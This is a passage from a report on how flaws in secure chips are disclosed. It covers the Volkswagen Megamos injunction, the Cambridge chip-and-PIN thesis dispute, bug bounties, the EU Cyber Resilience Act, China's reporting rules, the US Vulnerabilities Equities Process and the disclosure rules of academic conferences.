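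The researchers told the chip's manufacturer about the flaw in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference. Volkswagen heard about it only in May 2013, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). Volkswagen asked them to leave out the algorithm, and they refused. It then sued in the High Court in London, and the judge added Thales, the company that had designed the algorithm, as a party to the case.

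On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction. Motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013) explains his reasons. An earlier English judgment allowed people to reverse-engineer a product they had bought, even to learn encrypted information. But the researchers had taken the algorithm from Tango Programmer, a program that a Bulgarian company sold for €1,000. The program's developers might have worked out the algorithm legitimately, by cutting open a chip and studying its circuits, but this was uncertain. The judge found the program's origins "murky" and thought the researchers had made too little effort to check them. He concluded that Thales or Volkswagen would probably win at trial.

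He then weighed academic freedom against the risk of car theft and gave priority to car security. He thought the researchers could publish the paper without the algorithm and still show their peers what they had achieved.

The researchers withdrew the paper instead. Roel Verdult still gave a talk at the conference that August, but he couldn't discuss the flaw, according to Communications of the ACM. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) proved that the work already existed by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a value that would change if anyone altered the text. The paper appeared in August 2015, after a settlement in which they agreed to remove one sentence about part of the chip's calculations. Because of that change, the hash can't match the published version.

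The two-year ban seems to have achieved little. Volkswagen may have used the time to improve its newer cars, but the program that contained the algorithm was back on sale online soon after the ruling, and a thief could buy it for €1,000. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, made a similar criticism at the time. Motorlaw replied that what mattered was that Volkswagen and Thales knew of the weakness and could fix it. That is only partly true, because the cipher's weaknesses are in the chips, which people already had in their keys.

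The researchers' case had weaknesses too. According to Dark Reading's *How To Hack A Porsche Research Muffled*, Radboud University said the paper didn't describe an easy way to steal a car, and the researchers said an attack would take two days of computing on average. But the paper also describes two faster attacks, one taking 30 minutes and the other a few minutes, although both rely on chips that carmakers had set up badly. It includes a simple protection against the 30-minute attack, which owners could apply themselves with a suitable radio reader. If the researchers had published a shortened paper in 2013, owners could have had that advice two years earlier.

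### Why the two courts disagreed

Both courts considered Article 10 and ruled before a full trial. The English judge was mainly concerned with the algorithm's source. Jacobs's group worked out the MIFARE algorithm from cards and readers, while Verdult and his colleagues took theirs from another company's program. This suggests that researchers should record how they obtained each piece of information, and get it from the chip itself even if that takes longer.

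The courts also disagreed about who would be responsible for the harm. The Arnhem court placed responsibility on the company that sold the faulty chip, while the London court in effect placed it on the people who explained the fault. The London view makes more sense when publication gives criminals information they couldn't easily get elsewhere, which was doubtful for Megamos Crypto.

A vendor of a modern secure chip would probably find it harder to get such an injunction. Most of these chips use public algorithms, so there is less to keep secret. Infineon couldn't claim to own ECDSA. It could have claimed that its implementation was confidential, but Roche worked that out by measuring chips he had bought.

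### A letter to Cambridge

In December 2010 the UK Cards Association, which represented British card companies, asked Cambridge University to take down Omar Choudary's master's thesis. Choudary had designed a device for monitoring and testing chip and PIN payments, and his work drew on the "No-PIN" attack, which lets a thief pay with a stolen card without knowing the PIN. Anderson and his colleagues had reported that flaw to the industry in 2009 and published it in February 2010. According to iTnews' *Bank lobby warns Cambridge over IT security thesis*, the association called the thesis a "blueprint" for a device that could exploit the flaw, and worried that Cambridge might publish more damaging work in the same detail.

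Anderson replied to the association on Christmas Eve (Anderson 2010, *Responsible disclosure and academic freedom*). He said the thesis contained nothing new about the flaw and didn't include the attack code, which was already in the earlier paper. He argued that the device's main uses were defensive, because it let customers watch their transactions and let banks and shops test their suppliers' claims. He then had the thesis issued as an official technical report so that it would stay online permanently and be easier to cite.

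The association then wrote to a member of Parliament in April 2011, linking public disclosure to a section of the Serious Crime Act 2007 on encouraging or assisting crime. In a second letter, Anderson (2011) answered that the section requires intent, which he said researchers don't have. He also accused the association of misleading customers about card security. For example, he wrote, its website had described some PIN terminals as "Common Criteria Evaluated". After his group broke two widely used models in 2008, the association said it had evaluated them by a similar method of its own, and wouldn't disclose the details.

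Anderson's letter also announced that his group would stop reporting payment flaws to the association and would instead report them to the European Central Bank, national regulators and trusted people inside banks. The association had failed to get the thesis, which was already public, taken down, and had lost its early warning of unpublished flaws. Its own letter had also said that the No-PIN attack no longer worked. Anderson, who was hardly a neutral witness by then, reported that Barclays had only partly fixed the flaw and that the attack later worked again with a Barclays card in a Barclays terminal.

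Anderson could do this easily because Cambridge academics control their own web pages and he was a senior professor. Other researchers have had less support. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) found that researchers' experiences with university lawyers were more often bad than good. One researcher pointed out that these lawyers' job is to protect the university.

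### Bounties and their terms

Many vendors pay bug bounties to researchers who report flaws, usually with conditions about disclosure. Intel's *Bug Bounty Program* asks researchers to coordinate publication with the company. According to TechPowerUp's *Intel Tried to Bribe Dutch University to Suppress Knowledge of MDS Vulnerability* (2019), a researcher who accepted Intel's reward at that time also accepted a non-disclosure agreement. Accepting a bounty can therefore turn an embargo that depended on trust into one the vendor can enforce in court.

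The TechPowerUp article was about RIDL, a flaw that let a program read data an Intel processor was handling for other programs. VUSec, the security group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, was one of several teams that found flaws of this type. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Intel had offered VUSec a $40,000 reward plus another $80,000, which the researchers took as an attempt to get them to play down the flaw. They politely refused both. Intel replied that it works with researchers partly through its bounty programme and publishes the programme's requirements and awards on its website.

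TechPowerUp used the word "bribe" in its headline, which is stronger than the evidence supports. The account comes from the researchers, who published the flaw on the agreed day. But the way Intel split the money is odd. Bounties depend on severity, and SecurityWeek reported that in 2018 Intel had announced up to $100,000 for high-severity flaws and up to $250,000 for side-channel flaws like Spectre and Meltdown. If similar rates still applied, a $40,000 reward would have suggested a fairly modest flaw. Intel offered $120,000 in total, so it wasn't trying to save money. It may have thought its rules allowed only $40,000 and wanted to thank the group properly, or it may have wanted a low official figure. Intel's reply doesn't make clear which.

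Intel also influenced whether the teams could talk to one another. On its *MDS* website, VUSec thanks Intel for sharing the full list of finders and for allowing it to speak to the other academic teams from 1 May 2019, two weeks before publication. Even then, some teams felt unable to share their results. Gizmodo's *Intel Reportedly Warned of Critical Chip Security Flaws* reported that a group of universities disclosed another variant that November. VUSec said it had included this variant in its original report in September 2018, but Intel's staff had overlooked the sample programs. If the teams had been able to share results earlier, they might have noticed that the May fixes were incomplete.

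Accepting a bounty doesn't always stop researchers from publishing. In July 2018 Intel paid $100,000 to Vladimir Kiriansky, who had helped find a new variant of Spectre, just as he and his co-author published their paper. Intel had also sponsored part of the research. The terms matter more than the payment, and a researcher can safely accept the money if they include a fixed publication date.

### Samples, scope and severity

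Vendors can also make research harder without threatening anyone. They often require a non-disclosure agreement before supplying a secure chip's documentation or the special samples that let a tester load known keys. A researcher who signs gets better access but gives up control over publication.

Apple offers a milder version of this bargain. Since 2020 it has lent researchers iPhones with some protections switched off, on condition that they don't discuss a flaw until a date Apple sets. Google Project Zero declined to take part because the condition conflicted with its deadlines. Other researchers have reason to accept, because without such a phone they might never get far enough to find a flaw.

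Withholding documents mainly slows researchers down. Verdult and his colleagues note that the security of proprietary algorithms often depends on secrecy, and that the first attack often follows within weeks once somebody works out the design. The EUCLEAK attack took Roche much longer.

A vendor's scope statement lists the attacks its product is supposed to resist. Some limits are fair, since no cheap chip can withstand every laboratory attack. But an attack outside the scope often gets no bounty, patch or public identifier, so a researcher can spend a year on a real weakness and be told that the product works as intended.

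Severity ratings have a similar effect. Vendors usually score their own flaws from 0 to 10 using a public formula called CVSS. In version 3.1, the score is roughly the sum of two numbers, one for the damage and one for how easy the attack is, rounded up. Take a flaw that lets any attacker gain complete control of a system without much skill. The damage is worth 5.87 points. If the attacker can do it over the internet, the ease of attack adds 3.89 points, for a score of 9.8, which counts as critical. If the attacker has to touch the device, it adds only 0.91 points, for a score of 6.8, which counts as medium. (The score can go somewhat higher if the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.)

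Lowering a vulnerability's severity score because the attack needs physical access makes sense for a server in a locked room. But a secure chip's main job is to resist the person holding it, so even a complete break can be rated moderate. Yubico's "moderate" rating for EUCLEAK was therefore not unusual. A lower score can also mean a smaller bounty and a longer wait for a patch, and the finder can do little about the score except publish their own assessment.

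### CTS Labs and AMD

Researchers can put pressure on vendors too. In March 2018 CTS Labs, a small Israeli company, announced 13 flaws in AMD's processors and chipsets. Some were in the Secure Processor, the part of an AMD chip that guards its keys. CTS gave AMD about a day's notice, then published a website with names and logos for the flaws but withheld the technical details.

The website also had a disclaimer that CTS might have a financial interest in the shares of the companies it wrote about. On the same day, Viceroy Research, a firm that bets on falling share prices, published a report arguing that AMD's shares were worth nothing. AMD confirmed the flaws about a week later. It promised firmware updates and said that an attacker would first need administrator rights on the computer. Trail of Bits, which CTS had paid to check the work, had also confirmed that the flaws were real.

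The flaws were real, but CTS and Viceroy had greatly exaggerated what they meant for AMD. CTS's technical chief defended the short notice, arguing that finders should tell the public and the vendor about a flaw at the same time but withhold the technical details until there is a fix. His proposal is fairly close to the early notices that Google's Project Zero began publishing in 2025, but those don't describe the flaw or claim that it is a disaster. Google also doesn't gain if the vendor's share price falls, although it competes with some vendors.

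A finder with a financial interest has a reason to time and word the disclosure to cause the most alarm, and outsiders can't check the claims while the details are secret. Buyers were lucky that Trail of Bits had seen the work.

### How often threats work

Most threats never reach a court, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how common threats are. The best evidence comes from interviews that Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas held between late 2024 and early 2026, which Pisaniello and colleagues summarise. disclose.io's *Above the Parapets* (2026) reports that Park and Thomas spoke to 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, and to eight lawyers and other professionals who help researchers. disclose.io campaigns for legal protection for researchers, so it has an interest in the findings.

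Some of the researchers interviewed had abandoned projects, withdrawn talks or left a field. Contract law worried them more often than any anti-hacking law, because the terms of service of the systems they studied often restrict testing or publication. Others kept the flaws they found to themselves out of fear. Three of these researchers said people had offered them large sums for the flaws and their silence, and they couldn't always tell who was making the offer. A threat that stops a researcher from publishing can therefore leave them with an undisclosed flaw and a reason to sell it.

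Park and Thomas chose people who had already faced legal risk, so their study can't show what share of researchers ever face it. It also covers much more than chips. It does suggest that hiring a lawyer is worth the money, since one lawyer told them that vendors often withdraw a threat as soon as a lawyer answers it.

### Legal protection in 2026

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work. The code inside a chip is a copyrighted work, so reading it out can break this law. In 2001 the recording industry threatened a group at Princeton with legal action over research on copy protection for music. The group withdrew an accepted paper but presented the work at another conference later that year.

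The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has a narrow permanent exception for security testing. Since 2015 the Librarian of Congress has added a broader temporary exemption, which needs renewing every three years. During the 2018 renewal, the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that without this exemption the act would be a significant barrier to research on software flaws. The current exemption runs from October 2024 to October 2027. It covers good-faith research on lawfully acquired devices, in conditions designed to avoid harm to the public. It doesn't protect researchers from claims under other laws, and it doesn't let them give other people tools for getting past digital locks. It might therefore not protect an American team that published its attack hardware, as the TU Berlin group did.

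The Justice Department has told federal prosecutors since May 2022 not to bring charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. A later administration could withdraw this policy. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

European countries have made their own rules. These are four of them:

| Country | Protection | Conditions |
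|---|---|---|
| Belgium | The law allows research without the owner's consent | Report quickly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and publish only with the centre's agreement |
| France | The cybersecurity agency ANSSI need not pass a finder's report to prosecutors | Act in good faith and report only to ANSSI |
| Netherlands | Prosecutors' guidelines favour leaving careful finders alone | Go no further than necessary and report the flaw properly |
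| Portugal | A December 2025 law exempts good-faith research from punishment | Report at once, and take no profit beyond normal pay |

Belgium and France protect researchers partly on the condition that they keep quiet about their findings, which suits academics poorly when they want to publish. In late 2025, Britain promised to revise its anti-hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act.

All four arrangements mainly concern breaking into other people's computers. Someone who opens a chip on their own desk seldom does that, so trade-secret and contract law usually matter more. A 2016 EU directive allows people to learn a product's secrets by taking apart one they lawfully own, and US federal trade-secret law has a similar rule. American and European laws on chip layouts also allow people to copy a layout to analyse it.

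This would have strengthened the Radboud group's position, but it might not have protected Verdult and his colleagues, because the directive also covers people who ought to have known that their source had obtained a secret unlawfully. Researchers can also lose the right to take a product apart if they have validly agreed not to, so a vendor that sells chips only under contract keeps much of its control.

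### Vendors that invite attacks

A few vendors pay people to attack their chips and then publish the results. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller with defences against fault attacks. The company hid a secret in the chip's permanent memory and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract it. When nobody had succeeded after a month, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

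In January 2025 Raspberry Pi announced four successful attacks and paid each winner the full $20,000. One winner had presented his attack at a hacker conference a few days before the deadline. The others disturbed the chip with electrical faults or a laser, or read its memory cells with an ion-beam microscope. The company published the results and, that July, fixed several of the weaknesses with a new version of the chip. To counter the microscope attack, it suggested a different way of storing keys, which customers could use on chips they already had.

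Raspberry Pi paid $80,000 in prizes and learned of four weaknesses within months of launch, before most customers had built products around the chip. Its customers learned of them too. But a challenge tests only what its rules ask for, and a $20,000 prize may not tempt someone who could sell an attack for more. A challenge that nobody wins is also weak evidence of security, because the vendor rarely knows how many skilled people tried.

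Raspberry Pi risked less by running a contest to attack the RP2350 than a maker of passport chips would have, because the chip had no high-level Common Criteria certificate and the company could present successful attacks as a sign of openness. A certified vendor that ran the same contest might have to report each successful attack to its certification body, and could lose the points it had earned for keeping the design secret.

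## Laws that require telling a government

In most of the cases so far, a government learned of a flaw early only if somebody chose to tell it. Roche wrote to the French and German response teams on his first day, while Intel left the American team out of the Spectre embargo. Two laws now remove some of that choice. Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws to the state, and since September 2026, the European Union has required them to report flaws that attackers are using. Reporting remains voluntary in the United States, but federal agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell vendors about flaws the agencies discover.

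### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers nearly all hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. Most of its rules apply from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, the same day ENISA opened the reporting website.

Manufacturers must report a flaw only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The act's preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith research. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, such as an intruder putting malicious code into their updates.

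A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning once it is aware of the exploitation. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that awareness begins when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must describe the flaw in general terms and any measures users can take. A final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available.

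Each report goes to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but can delay doing so on security grounds, for example during a coordinated disclosure. In rarer cases ENISA gets only an outline at first. The manufacturer can ask for this if attackers have used the flaw in only one country, if sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests, or if sharing them would create an imminent high risk.

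The manufacturer must also warn affected users, and the response teams can do so if it is too slow.

This trigger will probably seldom apply to secure chips. A thief who copies the secret from a login key and puts the key back leaves the vendor no evidence. Nobody has publicly reported a criminal using EUCLEAK, so Infineon would have had nothing to report under the act. It is also unclear whether the Switch flaw would have qualified, since the people using it were mostly hacking their own consoles.

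### Chips that cannot be updated

The act lists microprocessors with security functions as "important" products, puts tamper-resistant ones in a stricter class, and lists smart cards and secure elements as "critical". These classes affect how strictly a product must be assessed before sale, but not when its manufacturer has to report a flaw.

From December 2027, products must go on sale without known exploitable flaws, and manufacturers must make sure that updates can correct flaws found later. Both requirements apply "where applicable", depending on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so the act presumably still allows bank cards whose code can't be changed. But a manufacturer that learns its product no longer meets the requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate, during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. If a chip's flaw can't be patched,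 withdrawal or recall may be the only options. This gives vendors a strong reason to design chips carefully, and another reason to argue that a flaw isn't exploitable.

Other parts of the act fit unpatchable flaws poorly. A manufacturer has to publish the details of a flaw once a security update is available, but a flaw in the silicon never gets one. The 14-day deadline for the final report may never start running either, although advice such as "use a longer PIN" could count as a mitigating measure and start it. The response team can ask for an interim report in the meantime. When a flaw has no remedy, the authorities may share information about it only with those who need to know.

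The rule on components should be more useful. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in somebody else's component once it confirms that its own product is affected. One exploited chip flaw could produce reports from many integrators, which would give the authorities the list of affected products that Roche couldn't get from Infineon. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but manufacturers don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws.

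### China's two-day rule

In China, a vendor that discovers a flaw in its product, or is told about one, has two days to report it to the industry ministry, even if nobody has exploited it. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued this requirement together in July 2021, as part of rules that Mok (2021) summarises in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The rules cover hardware as well as software, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists the two-day limit.

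Accounts differ on whether researchers have to report too. Lawfare, introducing a podcast on the rules, described them as requiring researchers to tell the government within 48 hours. Mok's summary places the duty on vendors, and HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* quotes an article of the rules that only encourages other people to report flaws to the vendor. The legal summaries probably describe the rules more accurately, but the ministry may expect more than the text requires. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company, which was not the vendor, hadn't told it promptly.

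China's rules also bar researchers from publishing details of a flaw before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to fix it, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Researchers may not give details to overseas organisations or individuals either, except the product's manufacturer, as Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) reported. A Chinese laboratory can therefore tell a foreign chipmaker about a flaw, but apparently couldn't ask CERT/CC to contact seven vendors, as Trail of Bits did with LeftoverLocals. It would presumably also have trouble writing a paper about the flaw with foreign colleagues. Chinese teams had already stopped entering Pwn2Own, an international hacking contest, after regulatory changes in 2017, its organiser said in Vumetric's *So nice of China to put all of its network zero-day vulns* (2021).

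The two-day rule can also affect embargoes that begin abroad. If a foreign vendor tells a Chinese integrator about a flaw in a chip that the integrator's products contain, the integrator appears to have two days to tell the ministry. Intel told Lenovo and Alibaba about Spectre and Meltdown before publication. If the rule had existed then, the ministry could have known months before the American response team.

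### The American process for withheld flaws

A researcher or vendor in the United States can report a flaw to CISA but doesn't have to. If they do, CISA promises not to submit the report to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for spying and other operations. Without that promise, some of them would probably stop reporting.

The government published the charter for this process in November 2017. A review board decides whether to disclose or withhold a flaw. Its members come from the CIA, the FBI, and the departments of commerce, energy, defence and homeland security, among others. Threatpost reported that the secretariat is run by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and is one of the agencies most likely to want to keep a flaw secret. If the board votes to disclose, the government should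 tell the vendor within seven business days "when possible". If it votes to withhold, it must reconsider the decision after a year, according to The Washington Times (2017).

Some flaws never reach the board. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) lists exceptions for flaws that foreign partners share and flaws used in sensitive operations. In Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that flaws obtained under non-disclosure agreements can also escape review. McDonald, a threat researcher at Core Security, thought the exception for partners was necessary because allies would otherwise stop sharing, but he agreed that agencies could use it to avoid review. The exception for non-disclosure agreements matters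 for chips because so much knowledge about them is already covered by such agreements.

### The same flaw in three jurisdictions

Suppose a private laboratory buys a foreign secure chip and finds an unpatchable flaw in its boot ROM. The laboratory tells the vendor the same day and wants to publish after 90 days. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. The vendor spends the first month briefing its main integrators, none of which are Chinese. The last row of the table instead assumes that an American agency finds the flaw.

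| Who finds it | Who knows after two days | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in the EU | Laboratory and vendor | Integrators too | Everyone |
| Laboratory in China | Laboratory and vendor; the ministry if the vendor counts as a provider in China or the laboratory reports to it | Integrators too, and probably the ministry | Perhaps only the same parties, if the laboratory can't publish without a fix |
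| Private laboratory in the US | Laboratory and vendor; CISA if the laboratory asks for its help | Integrators too | Everyone |
| US government agency | The agency | Probably the review board, and the vendor if the board votes to disclose | Vendor and its customers, or still only the government |

The European laboratory's government isn't told unless the laboratory volunteers the information, as Roche did. Lithuania has a stricter rule. People who look for flaws there must send their results within 24 hours to the national cybersecurity centre, which is under the defence ministry, or to the organisation they tested, according to HackerOne. That law seems to cover computer systems in use rather than a chip on a laboratory bench. If the chip had an EUCC certificate, the vendor would probably have to tell its certification body. If a thief then used the flaw and the vendor learned of it, response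 teams across Europe could know within days.

It is less clear how the Chinese rules would apply. A foreign chipmaker with no Chinese business might not count as a provider. It is also unclear when publication would be allowed if no fix arrives, because the rules are written as though one eventually will. On a lenient reading, a year gives any vendor a reasonable chance to produce a fix, but a laboratory may not want to risk its licence and contracts by relying on that reading. The rules don't stop the foreign vendor itself from warning its customers, though.

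An American agency has more reason to keep an unpatchable flaw secret than an ordinary one. Disclosure can't repair the chips already sold, and the agency can use the flaw as long as people use those chips. If few Americans use the chip, disclosure also protects fewer people at home. The charter tells the board to consider how severe a flaw is and how many people it could harm, so the board should weigh a flaw in a chip common in American login keys differently from one in another country's identity cards. The board might also withhold an unpatchable flaw again after the one-year review.

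The answers in the table change if the vendor briefs even one Chinese integrator whose products contain the chip. Whenever the vendor knows about a vulnerability, the ministry could then know within two days of that briefing, even if the laboratory is in Paris or Boston.

### Do these reports help spies?

A government that receives new reports of flaws could pass some to its own hackers before anyone can fix them. Lawfare described the Chinese rules as effectively supporting a stockpile for offensive use. Its guests, Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council and Kristin del Rosso of the security company Sophos, had written a report on how China manages flaws.

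Microsoft's 2022 report on digital threats gives some support to the theory. Microsoft had seen Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws in the rules' first year, and thought the rules were a likely reason. But investigators count only the attacks they detect, and Chinese hackers may have been improving anyway. Stronger evidence would be a case where a vendor reported a flaw to the ministry and state hackers then used it before the patch came out. Even then, the hackers might have found the flaw themselves.

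There is also some evidence that flaws reported to the ministry still become public. Mosk found that Chinese technology companies published more of their own flaws after April 2026. But a flaw might still have been useful to the state in the weeks before publication, so this finding doesn't settle whether the state benefits from the reports. Those weeks matter less for an ordinary flaw, which loses most of its value to a spy once users install the patch. A flaw in a chip's silicon would stay useful for years, though a spy would often need to get hold of the device.

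The American system invites the same suspicion. An official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) defended it by saying that the country had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws. In its first public tally, for 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws but not how many it had kept. The American process is more open than the Chinese one, because its rules are public and Congress receives reports, but outsiders can't check the balance between disclosed and kept flaws in either country.

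Europe's reports are less tempting to misuse, since at least one attacker already knows about each flaw. The act restricts how the authorities share reports, but its reporting articles don't forbid a government from using them for spying. The exception for a country's essential interests could also leave one government with details that its neighbours lack. A database of exploited flaws is worth stealing, so its security matters too. ENISA had the platform tested before launch and must tell the Commission and the national response teams about any security incident affecting it.

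### Why governments ask for warning

Governments issue many of the products that rely on secure chips, such as the Estonian identity cards that had the ROCA flaw, and can't replace or update them all quickly. Response teams also have to advise hospitals, banks and power companies, which may need weeks to find out where they use an affected chip. The Cyber Resilience Act gives this as its main reason for requiring reports.

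For secure chips, though, a warning after exploitation comes late. A government that issues passports needs to know about a flaw while it is still a laboratory result, and the European act leaves reporting voluntary at that stage. Voluntary reporting worked well for EUCLEAK, but only because Roche wanted the authorities to know. Anyone can send a voluntary report to a European response team, though the new platform can't accept one yet.

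China's rule provides the early warning, but it also informs a state that may use the information for attacks. CISA's approach seems better for finders because their reports stay out of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, even though CISA itself takes part in it. Government documents could reasonably combine an early duty to report flaws with a legal ban on using those reports for spying, but the ban would be hard to enforce, since the people who could check it would mostly work for the same government.

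The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's advice against routinely telling governments about vulnerabilities is now harder to follow. A vendor that needs a Chinese integrator's help to fix a vulnerability should assume that the Chinese government will know about it within days, so not telling CISA and the European response teams would mostly put American and European users at a disadvantage.

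## Academic publication and what the public record leaves out

Governments can order a vendor to report a flaw in a secure chip, but few tell academics what to do when they find one. Conferences do give academics rules. Academics need somewhere to publish, and a conference can reject a paper if the researchers didn't tell the vendor about the flaw.

Four venues matter most for chips. Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems (CHES) is the specialist conference. It began in 1999 and has published its papers in a journal, TCHES, since 2018. The other three cover all of computer security: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS).

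### How a paper disciplines disclosure

A conference paper ends the embargo on a date the vendor can't move, and it records how the vendor responded. For its 2026 conference, USENIX told authors to state whom they had notified and what the result was, so a vendor that ignores a report can expect its customers to read about that later.

Peer review also helps because hardly anyone except the vendor can otherwise check a finder's claim about a chip flaw before publication. At least three reviewers read each paper submitted to CHES. They seldom repeat a physical attack, since they would need the same chip and equipment, but they can judge whether the measurements support the conclusion. At its 2027 conference, IEEE S&P will publish a note of up to 500 words with each paper, explaining why the committee accepted it and what concerns remain, and the authors can add a reply. When a vendor and a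 finder disagree about severity, these notes will give readers an assessment written by neither of them.

All this affects only people who want to publish an academic paper. A company can publish on its own website at any time, and someone who plans to sell an attack won't submit it to a conference.

### The rules on telling the vendor

USENIX has the strictest rule. Its 2026 guidelines say authors should report a flaw to the vendor at once, because other people may find it independently and vendors need time to respond. Authors who want to wait have to argue that waiting is better for users, and the committee may reject a paper submitted with neither a report to the vendor nor a good argument. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 adopts the same policy and requires an ethics section in any paper that raises ethical concerns, such as one analysing real-world vulnerabilities. IEEE S&P strongly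 recommends telling the vendor before submission but allows authors until the rebuttal deadline, the last day they can answer reviewers' questions. TCHES has the shortest rule, which was a single sentence in its *Publication Ethics* as of February 2025.

| Venue | Rule | Latest date for telling the vendor | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX | "we expect researchers to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they are discovered" | Submission, unless the authors justify a delay | Possible rejection |
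| ACM CCS | "we follow the USENIX Security'26 Ethics Policy" | As for USENIX | As for USENIX |
| IEEE S&P | "Authors are required to disclose vulnerabilities no later than the rebuttal deadline" | Rebuttal deadline, unless the chairs agree to more time | Possible rejection |
| TCHES | "we expect authors to follow a responsible disclosure process" | None | None |

The TCHES sentence applies only "when applicable", and it uses the word "responsible", which CERT/CC considers too vague. Neither the CHES 2026 call for papers nor TCHES's *FAQ* mentions vendors' right to be notified. TCHES warns that it may reject a paper whose authors don't share what others need to reproduce the results, but it gives no such warning about failing to inform the vendor.

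The lack of a written disclosure rule at CHES has an innocent explanation. Much of the work there concerns faster or better-protected ways to run encryption, and authors who attack their own code on a development board have nobody to notify. The community is also small, and many of its members work for or with chip vendors, so the custom of disclosure may survive without a written rule. But CHES is where a flaw is most likely to be in silicon, and new authors will find the least guidance there.

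None of the four rules in the table distinguishes a flaw that a vendor can patch from one that it can't. USENIX does tell authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. A working group of the US-based Computing Research Association similarly said that it may sometimes be right to hold back results until efforts to mitigate the problem have succeeded (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*). An author who applied this advice literally to a flaw in a boot ROM might never publish.

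The rules are also vague about who counts as the vendor. A chip flaw can affect dozens of integrators, and academics tend to find this out late. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews 15 large disclosure and notification efforts. In one, the researchers who broke a common form of Wi-Fi encryption in 2017 began with at least six vendors and ended with 84. Coordinators such as CERT/CC can help in such cases, but Chen and van der Ham-de Vos think it is unclear how many academics know about this help, though USENIX recommends using a coordinator when a flaw is widespread.

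With physical attacks, the phrase "as soon as they are discovered" is ambiguous. Roche saw the leak behind EUCLEAK about two years before he could exploit it, and either date could count as the discovery. Reporting a suspicion may waste the vendor's time. But the vendor has the source code and can load known keys into its own chips, so it could often settle in weeks a question that takes an outsider years.

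In 2025, IEEE S&P considered 45 to 90 days' notice before publication ethical and did not require authors to tell anyone before submitting, as Cranor and colleagues record. For 2027, authors must instead notify vendors by the rebuttal deadline. Vendors will hear earlier in the review, but the rules no longer recommend a minimum notice period before publication. Accepted papers go online as soon as authors hand in the final version, within a month of acceptance, so an author who waits until the last permitted day to notify a chip vendor could leave it very little time before publication.

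USENIX required an appendix on ethics for its 2026 conference, but for 2027 the appendix is only "strongly encouraged". The 2027 call refers authors to the 2026 guidelines, which expect them to report vulnerabilities at once. If authors leave out the appendix, reviewers will have less evidence of whether they reported promptly.

Reviewers don't know who the authors are, and IEEE S&P asks authors to leave full CVE numbers out of submissions so that nobody can use them to look up the names. Reviewers therefore can't easily compare the authors' account with the vendor's advisory and mostly have to trust the authors.

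### Submission dates as a second clock

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the memory of Nvidia graphics cards that works even with error correction, Nvidia's recommended defence, switched on. The researchers told Nvidia on 29 April 2026, the day papers were due for the second round of ACM CCS. The timing may be a coincidence, but the conference's rules make it likely, because authors who submit before telling the vendor risk rejection.

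Nvidia asked for an embargo until 25 August, 118 days after the report, when it planned to publish a security notice. According to the ACM CCS calendar, the committee announced its decisions on 17 July and the final text was due on 13 September. The embargo therefore ended after the conference had accepted the paper and 19 days before the final deadline. An embargo until Christmas would have lasted past the conference in November.

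The next table shows how long a vendor would have before publication if the authors told it about the vulnerability on the day they submitted their paper. The TCHES figure assumes publication one month after the final version is due, as planned in TCHES's schedule. The IEEE S&P dates come from *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*.

| Venue and round | Papers due | Paper public | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
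| CHES 2026, fourth journal issue | 15 April 2026 | About 14 August 2026 | About 121 |
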